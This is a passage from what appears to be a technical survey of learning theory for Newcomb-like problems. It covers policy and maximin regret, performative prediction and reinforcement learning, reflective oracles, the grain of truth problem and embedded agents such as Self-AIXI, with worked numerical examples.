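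Batching changes what an agent learns in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last action. The box's contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so an algorithm with sublinear external regret learns to two-box. If the agent instead repeats one action throughout each batch of 100 rounds, one-boxing averages at least 9.9 per round, because the box can be empty only in the first round. Two-boxing averages at most 1.1, so the batched algorithm learns to one-box.

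Arora and colleagues note that bounded memory serves the same purpose as the fast recovery that Ryabko and Hutter assume, but it gives a concrete rate. The theorem does not cover a predictor that reads the agent's current policy, because it responds to more than the agent's past actions.

Bhatia and Sridharan (2020) ask more generally when sublinear policy regret is possible in *Online learning with dynamics*. In each round the learner selects a policy πₜ and incurs a loss ℓ(πₜ, xₜ, zₜ), where xₜ is the state of the environment and zₜ is the adversary's choice. The next state depends on the current state, the policy, the adversary and random noise. This setting can include predictors that read the policy, because the loss may be any function of πₜ. However, the learner must know the rule that determines the next state, and it sees the adversary's choices after each round.

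They bound the policy regret of the best possible algorithm by the sum of two main terms:

- **Stability.** Consider a strategy that always switches to the policy that would have had the lowest total loss so far. The stability term adds up the differences between what each chosen policy loses in the current state and what it would lose if the learner had followed it from the start. It is small if the strategy changes policy slowly and the effects of earlier policies fade.
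- **Complexity.** This term measures how closely the losses of some policy in the class can match a sequence of random signs. In a very rich class, some policy will look good by chance.

The proof shows that an algorithm with this regret exists but doesn't construct one. For MDPs with known transitions and adversarial losses, the bound is of order √T if the influence of the starting state fades fast enough.

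Bhatia and Sridharan also construct problems in which each term is unavoidable. In one family, the learner chooses a point and incurs a penalty for moving, equal to L times the distance from its previous point and capped at 1. Policy regret is at least √T for L below 1, √(LT) for L between 1 and (4T)^(1/3), and about 1.26 · T^(2/3) for larger L. Over a million rounds, the lower bound is 1,000 for a mild penalty and about 12,600 for a steep one, even though the only past choice that affects the loss is the previous one.

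Policy regret can also be too easy to minimise, since it compares the learner only with fixed policies. Suppose the loss in each round is a number between 0 and 1, plus a penalty of 1 if the learner repeats its previous policy. Every fixed policy incurs the penalty in each round after the first. A learner that keeps changing its policy avoids the penalty, so from the second round on it does at least as well as any fixed policy, even if it learns nothing.

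### Maximin regret

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses a different comparison. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations, rather than a single distribution. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret relative to the best reward that a hypothesis guarantees in its worst case. If r is the reward in one round, maximin regret over T rounds is

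T · (max over a of min over μ ∈ M(a) of E_μ[r]) − (expected total reward of the agent),

maximised over all environments that are consistent with M. Such an environment may choose a different distribution from M(a) in every round, and its choice may depend on the whole history. An "action" can also be a complete policy for an episode.

The first term of maximin regret, the reward that the hypothesis guarantees, depends only on the hypothesis, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how the environment would have reacted to other behaviour. To cover the adversary that never forgets the first action, a hypothesis in this framework must allow the maximum loss after either action in every round. It therefore guarantees zero reward, so no agent has positive maximin regret.

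Appel and Kosoy explain their choice by pointing to an impossibility result for robust MDPs, in which each state and action leads to a set of distributions over the next state. A robust MDP is equivalent to a game against an opponent who picks a distribution from this set. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study such games when the learner can't see the opponent's actions. They prove that regret against the best policy in hindsight can be at least of order

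min(√(2^H · K), K)

over K episodes of H steps. With 20 steps, regret can therefore stay proportional to the number of episodes for about a million episodes. With 40 steps, it can do so for about a trillion.

The proof uses another combination lock. At each step the learner sees one of two states, only one of which can still lead to the reward. The opponent randomly chooses which one in each episode, so the learner can't tell from the states whether it is still on the right path. To stay on that path, it has to combine the visible state with a secret bit for that step, which is the same in every episode. A policy that uses all H correct bits would succeed in every episode, but the learner must find it among 2^H possibilities using only the final reward.

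The opponent in this construction doesn't react to the learner, so external regret and policy regret are equal and the lower bound applies to both. Maximin regret avoids the problem because it doesn't credit the comparison policy with reward it could earn by exploiting a predictable opponent. However, the learner's guaranteed reward is low, because an opponent with full control over transitions and rewards could withhold the reward. Tian and colleagues describe the guaranteed value as a more modest goal, and some algorithms achieve sublinear regret against it.

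Kosoy gave a similar reason for not adopting minimax weighted expected regret, a decision rule by Halpern and Leung. Under this rule, the agent computes the expected regret of each action under each distribution in a set, multiplies it by the distribution's weight, and picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

Suppose lever 1 always pays 0.4, and lever 2 pays either 0 or 1. The maximin choice is lever 1, since it guarantees 0.4. Lever 1 has a regret of 0.6 if lever 2 pays 1, and lever 2 has a regret of 0.4 if it pays 0. With equal weights, the regret rule therefore picks lever 2. If the case where lever 2 pays 1 has half the weight of the other case, lever 1's weighted regret falls to 0.3, and the rule picks lever 1.

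Kosoy objects that minimising regret in this way does not combine well with learning. The closest learning problem is the adversarial bandit, and its extension to MDPs is subject to the exponential lower bound. Kosoy argues that even for bandits, a principled interpretation of the regret requires a hidden assumption that the adversary does not react to the agent.

### What maximin regret gives up

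An agent with low maximin regret may miss large rewards when the environment is better than the worst case. Suppose lever 2 pays 1 in every round, but the agent's hypothesis allows that it might pay nothing. If the agent always presses lever 1, it has zero maximin regret under that hypothesis, but its external regret and policy regret are both 0.6 per round.

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger comparison that partly closes this gap. It takes the worst case over only the policies the opponent actually used, not all those it could have used. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret against this comparison equals external regret. In the lever example, the comparison rises from 0.4 to 1 per round.

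This stronger comparison is still sensitive to rare events. If lever 2 has a payoff of 1 in 999 rounds and 0 in the remaining round, the worst case again includes a payoff of 0, so the comparison falls to 0.4 per round, or 400 in total. Always pressing lever 2 would have earned 999.

Adding narrower hypotheses to a learner's class can also raise the standard it must meet. The same environment may be consistent with several hypotheses, and a learner with low regret for all of them must do about as well as the most optimistic one guarantees. If the class includes the hypothesis that lever 2 always gives a reward of 1, and this is true, the learner must average nearly 1.

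In Newcomb's problem, too, maximin regret depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. The table gives the per-round regret of two deterministic agents against a perfect predictor, under two hypotheses that are both true of the predictor.

| Hypothesis | Guaranteed reward | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box may be full or empty, whatever the agent does | 1 | −9 | 0 |
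| The box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A learner with low regret for both hypotheses must one-box in almost every round. If it considers only the first hypothesis, it can two-box forever without regret, even though it earns a tenth of what it would by one-boxing.

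## Learning by comparing whole policies

A learner can find the best policy in counterfactual mugging without any hypothesis about the predictor. It commits to one policy for each episode, records the total reward, and compares the policies' average rewards over many episodes. This works for every Newcombian problem that repeats in independent episodes, as long as the predictor responds only to the learner's policy for the current episode.

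### Policies as bandit arms

Under these conditions, the distribution of an episode's total reward depends only on the chosen policy, and its mean is that policy's value. The reward already reflects the predictor's response. The problem is therefore a bandit with one arm per policy, and ordinary bandit regret equals policy regret because earlier choices do not affect later episodes.

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard bandit algorithm. Suppose there are K policies and T episodes, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

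1. The agent follows each policy for one episode.
2. Before each later episode, it gives every policy a score, which is the policy's average reward so far plus a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of episodes in which the agent has followed it.
3. It commits to the policy with the highest score, follows it to the end of the episode and updates its average.

With high probability, the true value of every policy stays within the margin around its average. The best policy's score is then never below its true value. A policy that is worse by Δ can therefore have the highest score only while twice its margin is at least Δ, so the agent follows it at most 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 times. Adding up the losses over all policies gives an expected regret of at most about

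4√(2KT ln T) + K,

which is sublinear for any fixed number of policies.

Counterfactual mugging has two relevant policies, paying and refusing, with values of 0.5 and about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. By the argument above, the agent refuses at most about 308 times in 10,000 episodes, and in a typical run it refuses about 65 times. Those 65 refusals cost it about 320,000 of the 49.5 million dollars it could expect from always paying.

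Unlike a value-based learner, UCB credits the prize to the policy of paying, which made the prize possible.

### The number of policies

UCB begins by trying every policy once, so it becomes impractical as the number of policies grows. With two actions, three observations and a horizon of five, the agent may have to act after any of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 sequences of observations, so there are 2¹²¹ deterministic policies, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶.

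Without further assumptions, no other algorithm can do much better. A predictor might choose one of these policies in secret and give a reward of 1 only if the agent's policy matches it at all 121 points. Each failed episode rules out a single policy, so the agent needs about 2¹²⁰ episodes on average to find the right one, or about 4 × 10²² years at a million episodes per second.

In an ordinary environment, an agent learns far more from each episode. A single episode passes through only five of the 121 points, so it is equally informative about every policy that would have taken the same five actions there, which is one policy in 32. After 32,000 episodes of random action, the agent has about 1,000 relevant episodes for each of the 2¹²¹ policies. In a Newcombian problem, those 1,000 episodes show how the predictor treats an agent that acts at random, and it may treat an agent that follows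 the policy in question quite differently.

### Commitment and carry-over

The bandit argument requires the agent to keep its chosen policy until the episode ends. Suppose the agent selects "pay" but recalculates after seeing heads, and refuses because that saves 100 dollars. A predictor that reads the agent's whole program foresees the refusal and withholds the prize after tails. The agent then records the average for refusing as the average for "pay". A programmer can prevent this by letting the agent change its policy only between episodes.

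The argument also fails if old policies affect new episodes. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose approval policy gradually changes the average credit score in a population. In each round, a fraction β of the average adjusts to the current policy and the rest carries over. The influence of earlier policies falls below one per cent of its initial size after seven rounds if β = 0.5, but only after about 460 rounds if β = 0.01. The bank can still compare policies fairly if it follows each one for a longer batch of rounds and ignores the first rounds of each batch, much as Arora and colleagues use batches against adversaries with bounded memory.

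Batches do not help against a predictor that reads the learning algorithm and reacts to policies the agent will try later. Suppose the prize in counterfactual mugging goes only to agents that would pay in every episode. UCB sometimes tries refusing, so it never receives the prize. Another predictor might reward only agents that would refuse in every episode. An agent that hears "heads" in the first episode has no evidence about which predictor it faces, so no algorithm has low regret against both. The traps in environments A and B have the same structure.

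### Randomisation and exploration

UCB's records determine its choices, so a predictor with access to those records can work out the policy. Other bandit algorithms, such as Thompson sampling, randomize their choice of arm. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for the episode, not to the probabilities of the draw.

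If the predictor sees only those probabilities, the arms no longer have fixed values. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem draws "always one-box" with probability p at the start of each episode, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. At any given p, two-boxing is still worth 1 more than one-boxing, so an algorithm that keeps its external regret low drifts towards two-boxing, as before. The agent can avoid this by treating each probability as a separate arm. With arms for p = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the values are 1, 1.9, 2.8, ..., 10, and UCB learns to choose p = 1.

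The learner also needs arms for random policies when the best policy is random. In Death in Damascus, if Death knows the agent's probabilities, both deterministic policies earn 0 and an even mix earns 5. A learner whose only arms are the deterministic policies has no regret against the best of its arms but earns 0. There are infinitely many random policies, so the learner can test only a grid of them, and a finer grid has more arms to test. If Death also foresees the random draw, every policy earns 0 and the extra arms don't help.

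Exploring within an episode changes the policy that the predictor responds to. Suppose the predictor gives the prize only to agents that would pay with probability at least 0.99, and the learner makes 5 per cent of its decisions uniformly at random. Even when it intends to pay, it pays with probability only 0.975, so it never receives the prize. It loses an average of 48.75 dollars per episode when it intends to pay and 1.25 dollars when it intends to refuse, so it learns to refuse. If it explored by committing to a different policy for a whole episode, it would discover the prize.

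### Performative prediction

The secret-policy problem is hard because the predictor may respond in completely different ways to two almost identical policies. If it always responds similarly to similar policies, the results of one policy also give information about policies close to it.

Perdomo and colleagues made this idea precise for supervised learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Traffic forecasts, for example, affect which routes drivers take and therefore how long their journeys last. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution D(θ) over data z. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on z, its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it produces:

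PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Let DPR(θ, θ′) be the expected loss of another model θ′ on the data that θ produces. A model θ is performatively optimal if it minimises PR. It is performatively stable if no θ′ makes DPR(θ, θ′) lower than PR(θ), so retraining the model on the data it produces would not change it. Stability corresponds to strong ratifiability in a Newcomblike decision process.

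The usual assumption about the response is ε-sensitivity, which requires the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) to be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

A one-dimensional example shows how stability and optimality can differ. A fund buys θ units of a share, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and negative values mean selling short. The trade costs θ²/2 in fees and moves the price by εθ on average, and the fund earns θ times the price movement. Its expected profit is therefore

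εθ² − θ²/2 = (ε − ½)θ².

If the fund takes an expected price movement m as given, its profit θm − θ²/2 is highest at θ = m. Each time the fund retrains on its own data, it therefore changes its trade from θ to εθ, unless it reaches the limit of −1 or 1. The table shows where it ends up if it starts with any nonzero trade.

| Price response ε | Retraining leads to | Expected profit there | Highest possible profit |
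|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | −1 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.75, zero is the only stable trade, and every other trade would earn more. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this failure can be arbitrarily large. For any Δ, there is a problem with a strongly convex loss and only one stable model, where that model has the highest performative risk, at least Δ above the minimum.

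Researchers still look for stable models because they are easier to find. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, the main methods only require retraining, stability is easier to certify than optimality, and the two coincide under certain conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that online learning algorithms with sublinear external regret achieve a generalised form of stability without any assumption about how the data respond. External regret and stability both involve comparisons that hold the environment's response fixed, whereas optimality involves a counterfactual comparison with the data that different decisions would have produced (*From Fairness to Infinity*, 2024).

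### Judging models without deploying them

Regret is measured against the performatively optimal model, so a method that settles on a worse stable model has linear regret. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) construct an algorithm with sublinear regret.

They start by noting that an ordinary bandit algorithm would waste information. After deploying θ, the learner has samples from D(θ) and knows the loss function, so it can estimate DPR(θ, θ′) for every other model θ′. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, ε-sensitivity implies that the performative risk of θ′ differs from DPR(θ, θ′) by at most Lε times the distance between θ and θ′. The learner can therefore discard a model without deploying it if the model's lowest possible risk under these bounds is higher than another model's highest possible risk.

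In the trading example, suppose the fund knows that ε is at most 0.25 and begins with θ = 0, so the price does not move on average. Without a price response, another trade θ′ would have earned −θ′²/2. The response can add at most 0.25|θ′|, so any trade larger than 0.5 in either direction must lose money, and one deployment has ruled out half of all trades. If ε could be as high as 0.75, the response might add 0.75|θ′|, and the same deployment would rule out nothing.

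The full algorithm works in phases with a shrinking tolerance γ, which begins at 1:

1. The learner chooses a grid such that every remaining model lies within γ/(Lε) of a grid point.
2. It deploys a randomly chosen grid point long enough to estimate the risk of every model on the resulting data to within γ.
3. It discards every model whose lower bound on risk exceeds the smallest upper bound by more than 2γ, and removes grid points that have no remaining models nearby.
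4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no grid points are left, then halves γ and starts a new phase.

The learner has to know L and ε in advance. Up to logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the loss function, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that its regret over T deployments is at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of nearly optimal grid points grows as the grid becomes finer. It is at most the number of parameters and can be much smaller if few models are close to optimal.

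For a million deployments with d = 1, the √T term is 1,000. The other term is 10,000 if Lε = 1 and 1,000 if Lε = 0.001. If the data do not respond to the deployed model at all, only the √T term remains, because data from any one model are enough to evaluate all the others. A bandit algorithm that observes only the deployed model's risk cannot evaluate the others this way, and its bound still depends on how sharply the loss changes with θ.

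If the response is strong, the bound still gets worse quickly as the number of parameters grows. Suppose there is one parameter for each of the 121 decision points, Lε = 1, and the zooming dimension is at its maximum. The bound on regret per round then falls like T^(−1/123), so it takes about 10¹²³ rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size, which is far more rounds than there are deterministic policies.

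A stronger assumption about how the data respond to the model can remove this problem. In a location family, the model only shifts the data: z = z₀ + Mθ, where z₀ is random noise and M is an unknown matrix. The price movements in the trading example have this form, with ε as the only unknown. Jagadeesan and colleagues estimate M by least squares and deploy the model whose risk could be lowest given the remaining uncertainty about M. The regret is then of order √T even when the performative risk has several local minima. With 121 parameters and one-dimensional data, it is of order 121√T, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 121,000 over a million rounds (0.12 per round). However, a predictor that gives the prize only above a threshold probability doesn't respond linearly.

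### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended these ideas to sequential decisions. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP M(π), as in a Newcomblike decision process. The policy π is performatively optimal if it earns at least as much in M(π) as any other policy π′ earns in M(π′). It is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in M(π). Sensitivity now means that transitions and rewards change at most in proportion to the change in the policy.

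Basu and colleagues split the shortfall of a policy π compared with the optimal policy π* into two parts. Write V(π, M) for the value of π in an MDP M. The shortfall is then

[V(π*, M(π*)) − V(π*, M(π))] + [V(π*, M(π)) − V(π, M(π))].

The first bracket is what π* gains from the environment's response, and the second is what the agent would gain by switching to π* while the environment stays the same. For an agent that always two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, the brackets are 10 − 0 = 10 and 0 − 1 = −1, which add up to the shortfall of 9. An algorithm that retrains on the current environment uses only the second bracket, so it counts one-boxing as a loss of 1.

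Recent work on stability concerns how much sensitivity a learner must assume. Mandal compares two definitions of stability for agents that draw a policy at random for each episode. Both measure how much the agent could gain by acting differently in each state of the MDP that its policy produces. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, while global stability weights it by how often the alternative policy would. The difference matters if the deployed policy rarely reaches a state that leads to a high reward, because local stability then gives little weight to mistakes there.

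Mandal proves that a learner can make the local gap shrink like 1/√T even if the environment responds to the policy in arbitrary jumps, but the global gap may never disappear. Mandal's algorithm leaves a global gap of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where ε_P bounds how far the transition probabilities vary between policies. No algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories can guarantee a gap below order γε_P/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the factors multiplying ε_P are 900 and 9, so the size of the unavoidable gap remains uncertain. A policy can be both locally and globally stable and still earn a low reward, as always two-boxing does.

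Some algorithms now aim at optimality instead. With S states and A actions, a randomized policy has S(A − 1) independent probabilities, so the gradient method of Chen and Huang searches in 121 dimensions rather than among 2¹²¹ policies. To come within ε of the optimum, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, and each evaluation must be accurate to order ε². If each evaluation averages independent episodes, that accuracy requires about 1/ε⁴ episodes per evaluation. The total is then about 1/ε⁸ episodes, so halving the error requires 256 times as many.

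Chen and Huang's polynomial bound is consistent with the secret-policy example because their full guarantee depends on adding a large enough reward for randomness. Suppose the agent makes each of its 121 choices at random, and the predictor gives a reward of 1 if they all match its secret policy. The chance of success is a product of 121 probabilities, so it varies smoothly with the policy. For the guarantee to apply to this problem, the weight λ on randomness would have to be at least 4. With λ = 4, choosing uniformly at random would earn a bonus of 5 × 4 × ln 2, or about 14 per episode without discounting, while the reward for matching the secret policy is only 1. The policy that maximises this modified objective is therefore almost uniformly random and almost never matches the secret policy. The algorithm can find it quickly because it doesn't have to find the secret policy.

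Experimental evidence for algorithms that aim at optimality is also limited. In a simulation, Chen and Huang's algorithm did better than repeated retraining, and Basu and colleagues describe the grid world they used as the only benchmark currently available for performative reinforcement learning.

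## Environments that contain a model of the agent

A learner can compare whole policies without knowing how the predictor works, but the predictor has to determine the agent's policy in order to respond to it. If the predictor is a program, it can do this by running or analysing the agent's program, so the environment contains a model of the agent. An agent's environment also contains models of it when other learning agents try to anticipate what it will do. If the agent also models the predictor, each model has to include the other.

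### The diagonal objection

One objection to these thought experiments is that a perfect predictor is logically impossible. Suppose a program P takes any agent's source code and returns "pay" or "refuse", depending on what the agent would do after heads in counterfactual mugging. An agent can defeat P in three steps:

1. It obtains a copy of its own source code, which is possible by a standard result in computability theory, Kleene's recursion theorem.
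2. It runs P on this code.
3. It refuses if P returns "pay", and pays if P returns "refuse".

P either returns a wrong answer or runs forever without making a prediction, so no program can predict every program correctly.

However, counterfactual mugging only needs a predictor that is right about the agent it meets. An agent that always pays, without running a predictor, is easy to predict. P can also predict agents that try to run P, if it has more computing time than they have. For example, if every agent must answer within a million steps, P can run the agent for a million steps to find its answer. The agent can't finish running P in that time, so it has to give some default answer, which P predicts correctly.

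The predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. If it is right with probability α, paying is worth 5,000α − 50 dollars on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − α) dollars, so paying is the better policy whenever α is above 0.505.

The definition of a Newcombian problem also avoids the objection, because the map ν takes a finite policy as its input, not a program. Predicting what the agent would do after heads only requires looking up the entry for heads in the policy's table of actions.

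The objection does succeed if the agent learns the prediction before it acts. Suppose the predictor announces "pay" or "refuse" and the agent then decides. One possible table is then "do the opposite of the announcement", which makes every announcement wrong. Such a problem is well defined only if it specifies what happens to agents with this table, for instance that the predictor stays silent.

### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

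*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a similar conflict for an agent that has beliefs about its own choice. There are n closed boxes, and the agent assigns a positive probability to choosing each of them. A predictor knows these probabilities and puts a reward in the lowest-numbered box that the agent expects to choose with probability at most 1/n. The agent can work out which box that is, but it must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n (90 per cent with ten boxes) to choosing a different one. If it became confident of choosing the right box, the reward would be in another box.

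Hoang finds that the better choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how much more the predictor knows about the agent than the agent does. Suppose the agent considers itself equally likely to take one box or two. The predictor has all the agent's information and more, and it fills the opaque box with a probability equal to its own estimate that the agent will take only that box.

If the agent expects this estimate to be either 0.6 or 0.4, the chance of a full box is 0.52 given one-boxing and 0.48 given two-boxing. A full box holds 10, so the difference is worth 0.4. This is less than the 1 in the transparent box, so two-boxing looks better. If the agent instead expects the estimate to be either 0.7 or 0.3, the chances are 0.58 and 0.42, so the difference is worth 1.6 and one-boxing looks better.

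Hoang points out that the ten-box problem can't arise for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which starts with a prior over all computable environments and maximises its expected reward. These environments are ordinary, so they can't respond to AIXI's policy or to its beliefs about its own choices. But when an agent is part of the world, other parts of the world can analyse it, and none of AIXI's hypotheses covers this.

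### The grain of truth problem

AIXI also has difficulty with other agents like itself. It is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses. More generally, a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than any of the environments it considers, so its hypotheses usually exclude environments that contain equally powerful agents.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in which each player has beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule and responds optimally. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy, if every player's prior gives positive probability to the policies that the others actually follow. This condition, which they call a grain of truth, is the realizability assumption for environments that contain other learners. The grain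 of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the optimal responses of agents whose beliefs range over that class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example of a grain of truth in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The example uses the class of policies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player who expects the other player to follow one of these policies cooperates until the other is likely enough to defect soon, and then defects forever. This response is also in the class, so two such players have a grain of truth.

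This property is easily lost. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, it no longer contains the optimal response. Adding the missing response does not solve the problem, because it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's optimal response, which may then be missing too. The class has to be rich enough from the start to contain the agents that reason about it. Infra-Bayesianism weakens this requirement by using sets of distributions, which can leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified.

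### Reflective oracles

Two agents that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulation contains another one. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) replace simulation with an oracle, an idealised device that all the programs share and can query about their own and each other's behaviour.

A query consists of a program T that can make random choices, an input x and a number p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if its answers satisfy two conditions for every query:

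- If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, this happens only when p is exactly the probability that it outputs 1. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but may give either answer for p from 0.3 to 0.5.

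This freedom is enough to handle an agent that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose the agent asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the agent outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If a is below ½, the agent outputs 1 with a probability above ½, so the oracle would have to say yes every time.
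- If a is above ½, the agent outputs 0 with a probability above ½, so the oracle would have to say no every time.
- If a is exactly ½, the agent outputs 1 with probability ½, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only a = ½ is consistent. The agent can't exploit the oracle's answer because the oracle makes a new random draw each time.

A predictor in counterfactual mugging can use the same oracle to award the prize with the probability that the agent would pay. The agent that does the opposite pays half the times it is asked and receives the prize half the times the coin lands tails, so it gains 2,475 dollars on average. The predictor has the agent's exact probabilities but does not predict the random draw.

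Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists. No program can compute one exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable. This means that a program can approximate its answers ever more closely, although nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. Their program chooses provisional answers to the first k queries and runs the queried programs for k steps to check for violations of the definition. It then moves to k + 1 queries with greater precision, and backtracks if no consistent extension exists.

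### Convergence to equilibrium

An agent with access to a reflective oracle can respond optimally to any environment that a program with access to the same oracle can compute. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and queries the oracle on whether that probability exceeds ½. For example, if the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random, but both actions are then optimal.

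The optimal agent is therefore a program with the same oracle as the environments it considers. Leike and colleagues prove that this also holds for Bayesian agents with a prior over the whole class of these environments. This result solves the grain of truth problem for agents that share an oracle.

A grain of truth does not guarantee good behaviour when the agents don't know the game. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which player 1 forever repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always choosing heads. Player 2 could instead win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither player experiments, because each believes that any deviation would very probably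 lead to zero reward forever.

Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it explores enough to be asymptotically optimal. The main theorem of Leike and colleagues applies to any agents that are asymptotically optimal in mean for the oracle class and whose policies are computable with the oracle. For every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1. A policy is an ε-best response if no other policy would increase the agent's expected discounted reward by ε or more from the current history, given the other agents' policies. The agents do not have to know the game, or even that other agents exist. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

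*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to more than two actions. It also proves a result for known repeated games that Wyeth and colleagues think the 2016 paper neither formulated correctly nor fully proved. The result is that Bayesian players who see each other's actions, know their own payoffs and have priors over the whole oracle class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, without deliberate exploration.

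Earlier impossibility results seemed to rule out such a class. One of them, by Nachbar, assumes that for every random policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class takes only actions that the random policy has a fair chance of taking. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle class violates this assumption. Their proof uses another policy, which goes through a list of all programs and in round t uses the oracle to act against the prediction for program number t. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one disagrees with this policy in at least one round.

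The least realistic assumption is that all players use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can give different answers where the definition doesn't determine the answer, so players with different oracles might mispredict each other. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general but speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

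### Why a best response may be a bad policy

These theorems concern agents that model each other, but they do not show how well an agent does when a predictor responds to its policy, because the definition of a best response holds the other agents' policies fixed while the agent's own policy varies.

When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary environment. The probability of its next observation, given its own history and action, is a ratio of two sums over what the other agents might have seen and done. The agent's own factors π(a | h) appear in every term of the numerator and denominator, so they cancel, as they do when an agent updates its beliefs in a POMDP. Wyeth and colleagues give the full calculation, which relies on the other policies staying the same whichever policy the agent follows.

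If one of the other agents is a predictor that has read the agent's program, replacing that program also changes the predictor's behaviour. The agent then faces a different ordinary environment. In repeated counterfactual mugging, for example:

| Agent's program | Ordinary environment it faces | Best response there | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | No prize after tails | Refuse | 0 |
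| Always pay | 10,000 dollars after every tails | Refuse | 4,950 |

The program that always refuses is an exact best response in its own environment, so it satisfies the conclusion of the convergence theorem from the first round. The program that always pays has an external regret of 50 dollars per round, so it does not satisfy the conclusion if ε is small. The theorem therefore favours ratifiable policies, and a program can satisfy its guarantee while having a policy regret of 4,950 dollars per round.

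Leike and colleagues also note that their learning agents need not act well after histories that never occur, because the agents can't learn what would happen there. But a predictor may respond to what the policy would do after those histories.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent could account for this dependence by treating its own behaviour as part of what it has to predict. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, partly does this. It keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected value, assuming that its later actions will follow its predictions about itself.

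For these predictions to become accurate, Self-AIXI's policy must be among its hypotheses about itself. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. However, Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself are separate from its hypotheses about the environment, so it learns nothing about the environment from its choice of action.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sets. Each hypothesis is a universe, which gives a probability to every complete history of actions and observations. The agent starts with a prior over universes and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation and after each of its own actions. It predicts what it would observe given that it takes each action, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. Meulemans and colleagues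 call this an embedded best response.

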